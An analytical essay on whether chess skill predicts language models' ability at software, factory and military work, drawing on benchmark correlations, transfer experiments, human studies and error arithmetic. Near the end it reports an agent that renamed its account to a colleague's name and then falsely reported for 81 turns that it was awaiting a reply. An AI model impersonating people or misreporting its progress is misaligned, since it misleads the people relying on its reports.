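Epoch AI has compared a wider range of benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. It used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, regardless of the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. A model's rank in mathematics therefore helps a good deal in predicting its rank in coding. These figures are for benchmarks in general rather than chess specifically.

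Correlations like these can arise even if the skills are unrelated within each generation of models. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, newer language models have had more computing power and better training, and they outperform older ones at almost everything.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the average for its generation plus an individual part, and that its individual parts on the two tests are unrelated. Let *G* be the variance of the generation averages, which rise together on both tests, and *P* the variance of the individual parts. The correlation across all models is then

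*r* = *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If the generation averages have twice the standard deviation of the individual parts, *G* is 4*P* and *r* is 0.8. This correlation is higher than Epoch AI's median, even though the correlation among models of the same generation is zero.

METR Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete and has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that this helps to explain high correlations, even on benchmarks where current models differ, such as the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

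People deciding whether to trust a model with a job usually have to choose among models released at about the same time, so it would help them to know whether the one that plays better chess is also better at other work.

### Two models released seventeen days apart

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, as R&D World reported, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives scores for both models.

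| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Puzzles | Finding the best move | 48% | 14% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 32% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 91% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 77% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recalling facts | 37% | 46% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 155 | 152 |

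GPT-5.2 solved more than three times as many chess puzzles as Claude, and with 100 puzzles, a 34-point gap is too large to be chance. But the two models were about equally good at fixing software, where Claude's lead was too small to mean much. The puzzle scores would therefore have misled anyone choosing a model for programming. Chess was a better guide to mathematics, where GPT-5.2 was also far ahead, though one pair of models isn't enough to show that skill at chess and skill at mathematics generally go together.

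The models had similar overall scores on the index, even though Chess Puzzles is one of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines to produce it. Because the index includes chess, some correlation between the two is built in, and a high correlation would be weaker evidence than it looked.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were strong in software relative to their general level. Their weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Models of similar overall ability can evidently have different strengths and weaknesses, and these can change from one release to the next.

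*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, which places chess among the other benchmarks, points the other way. Written when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best models, it groups the 27 benchmarks with enough data by how similarly models perform on them. It converts each score into a number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average. The distance between two benchmarks is the average gap between these numbers for the models that took both.

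Three methods of grouping all put Chess Puzzles with five tests of practical work: SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, Terminal-Bench, APEX-Agents and WebDev Arena. The hard mathematics tests were in other groups. The author did not know beforehand where chess would fall, and guesses that all six tests depend on reasoning through several steps.

This is the best statistical support for using chess as a proxy for office and software work, but it isn't strong. Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and the author doubts the groups will last. The method may also group benchmarks by age. A middling recent model scores near zero on a test that only recent models have taken, but high on a test that many old models have taken. Two recent tests will therefore tend to look alike. The chess scores came from the first version of Epoch AI's test, which has since been withdrawn.

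These comparisons all measure how good a model's moves are, not how often they are illegal. They therefore can't test the strongest form of the critics' argument, in which a model that loses track of the board also loses track of other work.

### One ability or many

For this argument, the reason models' scores rise together matters more than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the variation among models accounts for about half of it, and that every benchmark has a positive weight in that sum. These results may be somewhat exaggerated, because many models had not taken many of the tests and each missing score was estimated from five similar cases. A second, much weaker pattern combined strength at computer-based work with weakness in vision and mathematics. It was called "Claudiness"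 because the models that fitted it best were all Claude models.

The post describes two worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and a developer can only raise that ability or fail to. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

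Bad chess has a different cause in each of these two worlds. In the deep world, a model that plays badly has too little of an ability that it would also need in a factory. In the contingent world, it plays badly because its developer didn't work on chess, so the factory's owner should ask how much work the developer did on factories. Success at a game is just as ambiguous, as in the post's example of AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else.

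"Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness" considers whether models' skills improve together only because developers train them for many skills at once. It finds slight evidence for this in Anthropic's hard work on coding agents, which didn't produce outstanding mathematics as a by-product. It counts developers' heavy investment in specialized training data as stronger evidence, although that training might still carry over to other tasks. It suggests testing models on an unusual skill they haven't practised, to see whether the more generally capable models are better at it.

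*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an August 2026 post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single index with scores for four abilities for each model. The researchers named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and a leftover category for older question-and-answer tests. Using four abilities predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than using one. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and to get a stable answer the researchers had to assume a ranking among groups of people and a tendency for each model family to improve.

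Their formula adds the four abilities together, weighting each differently for each benchmark, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The critics think that without a world model, no amount of knowledge or fluency will make a complex project succeed. That would mean multiplying the abilities, so that one near zero ruins the result. The researchers tried a multiplying formula too, and their calculation didn't converge on an answer. With so little data, this doesn't refute the critics, but it means the benchmark scores don't support their view.

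### Skills that come apart within chess

Even within chess, language models can do well at one skill and poorly at another that seems inseparable from it to a human player. *ChessArena* tested whether models could identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves when given the position. It also gave them 1,008 puzzles, counting each as solved only if the model found every move. These are the scores of four reasoning models from 2025, which were not given a list of legal moves in the puzzles.

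| Model | Pieces identified | Listed moves that were legal | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.5% | 19.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100% | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 7.1% |

All four models could read the board and apply the rules almost perfectly, but o3 solved about eight times as many puzzles as DeepSeek-R1. A cap on reply length may have hurt models that reason at length. Even so, no one could have predicted the third column from the first two.

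The gap between skills widened when the models had to write out the position from the moves alone. DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 100 positions right and Doubao got 1. The test was strict, since the whole FEN string had to be correct, and many answers got even the move number wrong. Still, a tester would have concluded that the models understood the board very well if they were given the position, but not at all if they were given only the moves. If one chess task is such a poor guide to another, applying a chess result to work such as supply lines or payrolls requires a good deal of evidence.

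### What chess training does for other skills

Another way to look for a shared ability is to test for transfer, which is improvement at one task from practice at another. If chess and other work depended on the same ability to track a situation, training a model to play much better chess should also make it better at the other work.

*ChessArena* reports such an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on conversations about chess and on examples from games between models in their arena, including the models' written reasoning. They then had it practise choosing moves, with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis. Without a list of legal moves, its share of legal answers rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. With the list, its share of puzzles solved rose from 1.4% to 10.5%. It improved a lot but was still a weak player.

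The researchers then gave the model tests unrelated to chess. For comparison, they also trained versions that practised mathematics instead of chess, only some of which were first trained on the chess examples.

| Training | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.90 | 18.61 | 25.19 | 73.25 |
| Chess examples, then chess practice | 48.00 | 19.30 | 25.19 | 72.25 |
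| Chess examples, then mathematics practice | 42.40 | 19.70 | 25.19 | 73.25 |
| Mathematics practice only | 28.00 | 21.30 | 25.19 | 77.47 |

Only ZebraLogic shows a large gain from chess. In its logic puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and which phone and favourite book each person has. The share solved rose from 70.3% to 92.2% for small puzzles and from 12.1% to 55.4% for medium ones.

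The other results show little or no benefit from chess training. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain there is a fifth of a problem. The paper's main text lists LiveCodeBench among the benchmarks that improved, but the fully trained model's score was identical to the original's. Adding chess to a mixture of mathematics and coding practice raised the LiveCodeBench score from 28.24% to 30.53%. These percentages fit a set of 131 problems, so the improvement would be three problems, well within chance. On two other tests, one of coding and one of reading comprehension, the chess-trained model did slightly worse than the original.

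CRUXEval is the most relevant of these tests to the critics' argument, because a model must keep track of changing values to work out what a short program does. If chess had taught Qwen a general ability to follow a changing state, its CRUXEval score should have risen, but it fell by one point.

The researchers offer a plausible explanation for the improvement in logic puzzles, which is that after chess training the model worked through the clues in orderly steps and checked its answer against them at the end. It could have learned this habit from the written reasoning in the chess examples, even if the chess itself didn't matter. Results from the comparison versions are consistent with this, since practising mathematics helped far more with ZebraLogic when the model had seen the chess examples first. The researchers also ran every version with Qwen's built-in reasoning mode turned off, so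 the model had more to gain from learning to write out its working. To show that chess itself caused the improvement, they would have needed another version trained on an equal amount of careful reasoning about a different subject.

### What chess skill shows about people

The belief that chess reveals general ability is based on human players, and even among people the link is modest. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. If both followed a bell curve, the better chess player of two people picked at random would also have the higher cognitive score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

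How well chess skill predicts other abilities depends on who is in the sample. The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked players. Ranked players have all practised a great deal and probably differ less in ability than the general population, so practice and experience account for more of the differences between them. Language models released around the same time by competing companies may resemble ranked players in this respect, because models of similar overall ability can have had very different amounts of chess training.

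Chess lessons don't seem to improve other skills much either. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, found that children who took lessons did about a third of a standard deviation better than those who didn't. But most of the studies they reviewed had no comparison group doing another new activity, so the gain could have come from the novelty or the extra attention.

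The two psychologists therefore ran their own experiments, which they describe in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the larger one, 233 pupils in the third and fourth grades learned chess, learned draughts or had ordinary lessons. After 25 hours of chess, the chess group had no statistically significant advantage over the others at mathematical problems. A smaller experiment with Go instead of draughts gave a similar result.

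These findings undermine the intuition behind the critics' argument, but they don't include the corresponding figures for language models. People and models have very different abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. A person who had read thousands of chess books and still moved pieces that weren't there would probably have serious trouble with most jobs. That judgement is based on experience of how abilities go together in people, and it may be wrong for a language model.

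### How far one chess result should move an estimate

A correlation describes a group of models. To judge a single model, it is better to compare how often capable and incapable models fail at chess. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of being capable of some job. Suppose also that 60% of capable models and 95% of incapable models fail at chess. Out of 200 such models, 100 are capable and 60 of those fail, while 95 of the 100 incapable ones fail. A failed test therefore leaves a chance of capability of

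60 / (60 + 95) ≈ 39%.

Only 40 capable models and 5 incapable ones pass, so after a pass the chance is

40 / (40 + 5) ≈ 89%.

In this example, failure lowers the estimate by 11 points and success raises it by 39. Failure is weak evidence because it is common among both capable and incapable models, while success is strong evidence because incapable models rarely succeed. The result depends heavily on how many capable models fail.

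| Capable models that fail at chess | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 60% | 39% | 89% |
| 90% | 49% | 67% |

The critics write as if something like the top row were true, so that capable models almost never fail at chess and a failure is close to disqualifying. If 90% of capable models failed, a failure would change the estimate by only about one point, and the test would hardly be worth running on a model that was likely to fail it. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the chess puzzles but did as well as its rival at fixing software. Such models would be rare if the top row were true, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

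The answer also depends on what counts as failing. Many capable models will lose to a strong club player, as most capable people would. Far fewer capable models should fail to make legal moves when they can see the board and have plenty of time to reason, so that failure is stronger evidence against a model than losing to a strong player.

Passing a chess test is stronger evidence of general competence when fewer incapable models can pass. Deep Blue would have passed any chess test but could do no other job. If developers trained their models specifically for chess, as Kreinin suspected they might, more incapable models would pass. If 30% of incapable models passed instead of 5%, and 40% of capable models still passed, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a model is capable from 50% to only 57%.

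The starting estimate also matters. On the original numbers, someone with good grounds to think a model 90% likely to be capable would still think it 85% likely after seeing it fail at chess.

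## How armies, factories and software projects differ from chess

How much a failure at chess should count against a language model depends on what the job has in common with chess. Several features of a task besides its size affect whether a model can do it. The critics compare the tasks by size, and chess is the smallest.

| Feature | Chess | War | Factory | Software project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
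| Rules | Fixed and complete | Physical limits, and laws the enemy may ignore | Procedures, plus machines that wear and break | Exact for the programming language, vague for what the customer wants |
| Current state | Both players see all of it | Partly hidden, partly faked | Partly measured, with records that drift | Readable files, less visible behaviour in use |
| Opponent who exploits errors | Yes, on every move | Yes | No | Usually only attackers |
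| Checking a step | Legality at once, quality only with an engine | Seldom before it counts | Inspection and measurement | Compilers, tests and review |
| Undoing a step | Never | Seldom | Rework or scrap, until the product ships | Easy for code, hard for payments and messages |
| Dividing the work | No | By unit | By station | By module |
| Notes and tools | Forbidden | Normal | Normal | Normal |
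| Grading | Win, draw or loss | Disputed, sometimes for years | Output, defects and cost | Tests and users, with partial credit |
| Skilled practice in text | Millions of complete games | Histories and manuals | Manuals, with much know-how unwritten | Vast amounts of code, less on how people wrote it |

### Where chess is the easier task

The critics are right that chess differs from war, manufacturing and software work in its information and rules. Chess players see the whole position, and nobody disputes a checkmate. A commander has to judge where the enemy is from reports that may be hours old or deliberately false. A factory manager works from stock figures that don't quite match what is on the shelves. A programmer can read every line of the code but may have to guess what the customer wants, which the customer may not know either.

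Features like these make work harder for language models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR rated software and research tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". A task got a point for each kind it had, such as using up a scarce resource, being hard to reset, allowing irreversible mistakes, or having surroundings that changed while the worker did nothing. On one large set of tasks, each point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. No task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

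These models dated from spring 2025 or earlier. The researchers also chose the properties partly because they expected models to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but their success on those tasks rose about as fast over time as on the tidier ones.

Herbert Simon was one of the three researchers who had placed chess at the core of human intellect in 1958. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) called the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems "vague, fluid" and argued that even chess looks ill structured on closer inspection. The rules define checkmate exactly, but no player can calculate far enough ahead to derive every move from that goal, so players pursue vaguer aims such as a safe king. Simon saw no reason to think that AI needed new concepts to handle ill structured problems.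 He did not demonstrate this, but his argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks vagueness alone puts a task beyond a machine.

### Where chess is the harder task

In chess, a single mistake can lose the game. Between good players, losing one piece is usually enough, because the opponent is looking for exactly that mistake. A player who makes thirty-nine good moves still loses if the fortieth allows checkmate. By contrast, a factory worker who strips the thread of a bolt loses only the bolt, and a programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and corrects it within a minute.

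Chess also rewards exact search many moves deep. A queen sacrifice that works against every reply but one can lose the game. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that such planning is much less useful outside games. The world contains so many people and so much chance, they argue, that beyond some horizon even a very able planner predicts no better than someone using simple rules of thumb. They were writing about whether AI could seize control from humans, and they offer this as a considered opinion, without measurements. If they are right, weakness at deep search is a much smaller handicap for a manager than for a chess player.

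In unaided chess, the player also can't use notes or tools, or share the task with anyone. All of these are normal at work, where nobody expects an engineer to finish a large design alone.

### Moravec's observation

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to what is difficult for machines. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic example in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By then his university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves. Yet the robotics of the day, he wrote, could have produced only "a complex and unreliable machine" for finding and moving the pieces. He concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. He thought people don't notice how hard seeing and moving are because evolution had worked on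 those abilities for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox as a general rule. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find these cases dull and talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty look more opposed than they are. The essay adds that computers reasoned well only in closed domains with fully specified rules, and that the main obstacle elsewhere may be the lack of a verifier. A chess program can play millions of games and have each result scored immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way.

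Moravec's ranking of tasks also fits language models badly. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he imagined human abilities as a landscape that machines would gradually flood, with chess in the foothills and social interaction among the high peaks. Language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could play sound chess. The warning against judging a task's difficulty by human effort still applies to them. Chess may be small and still be hard for a system that learned mainly by predicting text.

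### The arithmetic of errors and checks

Suppose each of a player's 40 moves independently has a 1% chance of being illegal. The chance of a game with no illegal moves is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Now suppose a job also takes 40 steps with a 1% error rate, but a check catches 95% of the errors before they count. An uncaught error then happens about once in 2,000 steps, and 0.9995^40, or about 98%, of the jobs have none, even though the worker still makes errors on 1% of steps.

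If *e* is the error rate per step, *c* the share of errors caught and *n* the number of steps, the chance of a clean job is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

With *e* at 1%, longer jobs need much better checks.

| Steps | No check | Check catches 95% | Check catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 200 | 13% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 0.7% | 90% |

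Moravec cites William Shanks as a human example of unchecked work. Shanks published 707 digits of pi in 1873 after calculating by hand for several years. Because of one mistake, every digit past the 527th was wrong.

A check helps less than its catch rate suggests if it can never detect some errors. If it always misses a fifth of the errors and catches 95% of the rest, the share of clean 40-step jobs falls from 98% to 91%. Adding another check that misses the same fifth raises the share only to 92%. This is a danger when one language model checks another's work from the same information.

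Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show what checking every step can achieve. They used the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle behind Marcus's doubts about entrusting infrastructure to language models. Their system gives each move to a fresh call of a model, which sees only what that move requires. It discards replies that show signs of trouble, such as a broken format, and collects answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

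*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If the model has a 99% chance of getting each step right (*p* = 0.99), requiring a lead of four votes reduces errors to about one in 96 million steps. That would give a 99% chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves needed for twenty discs without an error. The real system completed more than a million steps without an error, and relatively small models without reasoning training were enough. But somebody had already divided the task into small steps, and the method works only if mistakes vary from one sample to the next, because voting can't correct a step that the model misreads in the same way every time.

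The formula also assumes that one error doesn't cause another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. They still became less accurate over long runs, and inserting wrong answers into their earlier output made them worse. The paper also points out that small gains per step compound. Halving a 1% error rate doubles the number of steps a model can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to 50%, from about 69 to about 138.

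Correcting errors late can be almost as valuable as preventing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an error already present has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs errors, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding such a failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, its chance of avoiding failure rises to about 60%.

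Nobody knows whether the risk of failure in real tasks stays constant as the work proceeds. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant, in which case doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the usual graph of success against task length can't establish this, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

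Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and half have a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 40 steps, nearly all the riskier tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.2%, although no task has become safer. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests the risk may even rise within a task, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

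### Software projects

Software has the best checks of the three kinds of work. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many errors within seconds. Automated tests check that the program behaves as the programmers expect. A colleague can review each change, and version control, which stores every earlier state of the files, can reverse it. The work also divides into modules, so a programmer can change one without remembering the details of all the others.

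Kreinin is right that managing a large code base requires a model of the program, but much of that model can stay in the files. A programmer renaming a function can search for every place that uses it instead of remembering them all. Kreinin's own habits reflect the value of checks, since he uses language models only for small, self-contained functions whose behaviour is easy to specify and test.

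Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and version control can restore files but can't undo a program's effects on the outside world. If a program has charged a customer's card, reverting its code won't reverse the charge. If the confirmation gets lost, the agent has to find out whether the payment went through before trying again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models repeated such an action in 56–74% of cases. They also report that adding a check, in the form of a label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

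*Process vs. Product*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that models face a different difficulty because they learn from finished work, and so see working code but not the debugging that produced it. A chess game record shows more of the process, since it contains every decision in order, though not the moves a player considered and rejected. The essay acknowledges that models can get around the problem by practising through trial and error wherever something can grade the result. Software offers more automatic grading than most work, so developers can train models on the process as well as the product.

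### Factories

A factory has no opponent looking for its mistakes, and it can benefit from partial success. If 97% of its parts are good, it can sell those. Gauges and cameras can measure each part as it comes off a machine, and workers can repair or scrap a bad one before it reaches a customer.

Inspectors often examine only a sample of the parts. If 1% of the parts are faulty, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of containing at least one faulty part. If a worn tool raises the fault rate to 10%, the chance is more than 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a process has gone badly wrong, but it often misses rare faults. One undetected fault in a brake part or a medicine can kill someone, so plants that make these products need tighter checks.

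A model running the plant would also have to keep track of conditions that change even when nobody acts. Deliveries arrive late, stock runs out and machines drift out of adjustment. Reordering a part because the model has lost track of an earlier order is similar to trying to move a knight from a square it has already left. In a simulated vending business that Wang and colleagues mention, every model had runs that broke down, some because the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. But a factory can keep its orders in a database and count its stock every week, so a wrong count one month need not ruin the next.

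Moravec's point about perception applies most directly here. A language model can write a sensible production schedule but have no way to notice that a bearing sounds wrong. It would rely on sensors and people for that information, and much of what those people know has never been written down. This is a serious limit, but chess played in text doesn't test for it, because the model receives everything about the game as symbols.

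### War

In war, as in chess, an opponent benefits from every mistake, but war is less clear because the enemy hides its forces, stages deceptions and changes its methods when they stop working. Losses are also permanent. The critics' instinct is therefore sounder about war than about factories or software projects.

An opponent also undermines the arithmetic, which assumes that errors are random and equally likely at every step. An enemy will try to create the situations where errors are most likely. Balogh and Jelasity's adversary did this to their chess models, and it caused illegal moves in more games than a random opponent did. If an enemy can raise a commander's error rate from 1% to 5% a step, the chance of completing 40 steps without an error falls from 67% to 13%.

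In battle, few checks can catch an error before it does harm. Staff officers can look for flaws in a plan, units can rehearse it, and a second source can confirm a report. These checks help when there is time for them, but they test the plan against what the planners believe about the enemy, which may be wrong. Once an attack begins, commanders may learn of a mistake too late to reverse it.

War is more forgiving than chess in some respects. An army can hold troops in reserve, and it can lose a battle and still win the campaign. It can also divide the work. If a commander explains the purpose of an order, the officers on the spot can adapt when the situation changes, so no one person has to keep track of everything exactly. Much of running an army is moving fuel, food and spare parts, which is more like running a factory than fighting a battle, although the enemy attacks the deliveries. A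 model might be able to do some of this work but still be unfit to command.

Command is also among the hardest kinds of work to grade. Barak and Edelman distinguish products that people can judge on their own merits, such as a bridge design, from long-term strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expect AI to have a much greater advantage at the first kind of work. As evidence that leadership depends less on raw reasoning, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and future heads of large companies about 0.85. The comparison is suggestive at most, since medical schools select for academic ability and companies don't have to, but it doesn't support the idea that a commander must above all be excellent at calculation.

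### What survives of the critics' case

Long projects require keeping track of a changing state, and language models sometimes fail to do this outside chess. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes several such failures by agents, which are models that act through software tools. After a slow page load, one agent treated the profile still on screen as the one it had tried to open, and edited the wrong person's profile. Another kept using old column names in database queries after the names had changed. A third kept issuing commands that depended on an earlier one the system had refused to run.

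Wang and colleagues describe a stranger case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each step after the first mistake followed from a false belief about the state of the office.

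An agent is more likely to recover from a mistake when it gets an explicit sign of it. *ASIWorld* (2026) put agents in a survival game and found that most of them eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as an attempt to build on an invalid site. They did worse without an error message, and tended to overlook details they had read early on. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed an explicit tool error in 91% of trials, but noticed a plausible but wrong value in only 59%. This supports the critics' best argument, that an illegal chess move exposes a kind of error that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

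For an employer, the most worrying evidence is that agents can fail even when they have information that contradicts their mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, most of them attempts at answering questions by searching and using tools. In 68 of these, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 60 of the 68, an agent had received that evidence and either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. Unlike a blindfold chess player, who can't see the board, these agents had the evidence in front of them. However, Claude labelled the runs and no human checked its judgements. The study also included only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence and succeed.

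Separate checks can make up for some of this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents rarely caught their own errors, but a small separate model could locate them. *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) made agents confirm that the conditions for their current goal still held, and return to an earlier goal if they didn't. This raised success for every combination of model and test in the paper.

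Restoring an earlier state alone is less effective. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to the moment before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have resumed from a correct record and made the same mistake.

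## When a cheap chess test is worth using in place of the real task

A chess test requires much less setup than a test of realistic work. Researchers could watch an agent rename itself "Alex Turner", for example, only because they had a simulated company to put it in and a full record of its actions. For chess, a program can generate the positions, an engine can grade the moves, and a whole game costs between about two cents and $23. This low cost is a large part of why people test chess so often, and it is the best practical reason to use chess as a proxy for work that is expensive to test directly.

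### What a chess test costs

Puzzles are the cheapest kind of test. Epoch AI's generator found about one suitable position in every five simulated games, so its 100 puzzles took roughly 500 games, and nobody had to write or mark them by hand. Testing a model on one puzzle usually takes a single request. By 16 October 2026, two days after releasing version 2, Epoch AI had 14,800 answers to the new version, or 148 passes through the set. The limit of a million output tokens per puzzle also caps the cost. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the output for all 100 puzzles would cost at most $1,000.

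Epoch AI, which made the test, writes that "the broader significance of chess is low". The test is cheap, still hard for models, and easy to make harder, and Epoch AI calls it a "lite" version of more elaborate tests based on video games. Epoch AI therefore treats it as a substitute for other tests of reasoning rather than for a job.

Whole games cost more because the model must answer dozens of times. Kolasani and colleagues recorded the average cost per game for models on their leaderboard, and the last column here shows that cost multiplied by the 30 games in their standard test.

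| Model and effort | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Cost of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 8 | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| o4-mini (low) | 680 | $0.53 | $16 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 2,156 | $1.11 | $33 |
| o4-mini (high) | 5,695 | $2.71 | $81 |
| o3 (low) | 1,928 | $8.17 | $245 |
| o1-preview | 2,660 | $22.56 | $677 |

GPT-4.1 Mini was cheap to run because it wrote little more than its moves. Other models were cheap because they broke the rules of procedure and lost early.

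Estimating a model's rating costs more than testing whether it passes or fails. o3's rating of 758 is based on 197 games against Dragon, which would cost about $1,600 at o3's average cost per game. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Forty games with o4-mini on medium effort cost about $44 and gave a margin of 108 rating points either way. A margin of 54 points would take 160 games and cost about $177. At $15 a game, which Bhaskar and colleagues often exceeded with GPT-5.6 Sol, 160 games would cost $2,400.

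A chess test can give a meaningless result if the money runs out partway. The blog post *LLMs and path autonomy* describes a match between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both on high reasoning effort and each with $15 of tokens. GPT-5.5 won the first game, spending $8 to Claude's $5. During the second game GPT-5.5 used up its $15, the program began playing random moves for it, and Claude won. The match ended 1–1, but the second result mostly reflected GPT-5.5's budget.

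Kolasani and colleagues called their games against a random mover a "cost-effective gating mechanism" for their games against an engine, but both tests were chess. Using chess to screen models for a different job requires evidence that performance on the two is correlated, and that evidence is limited.

### What it costs to test the job itself

For software, a chess test is no longer much cheaper than the real task. Acher and Jézéquel's coding agents typically built a working chess engine for about $40 of computing, less than the cost of three of the Princeton games with GPT-5.6 Sol. Building an engine is a small software project, so it tests some of what a software company wants to know. The company can test its own kind of work more directly by collecting bugs its programmers have already fixed, giving the model the code from before each fix, and running its own tests on the result. Most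 of the cost is the time people spend choosing the tasks and reading the answers.

Tests that cover many professions take more effort to build than a chess test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers in fields such as chip design, finance, law and software engineering. Once the tasks exist, testing another model on them takes much less effort. But a buyer needs to check the results for the field they care about, because GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall and did badly at software engineering.

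The critics' argument for using a cheap test is strongest when the real task is war. Nobody can rehearse a war, and a general who puts a model in command to see how it does may lose the army. If a chess test costing a few hundred dollars shows that a model loses track of the pieces, the critics can argue that it would be reckless to ignore the warning merely because chess differs from war.

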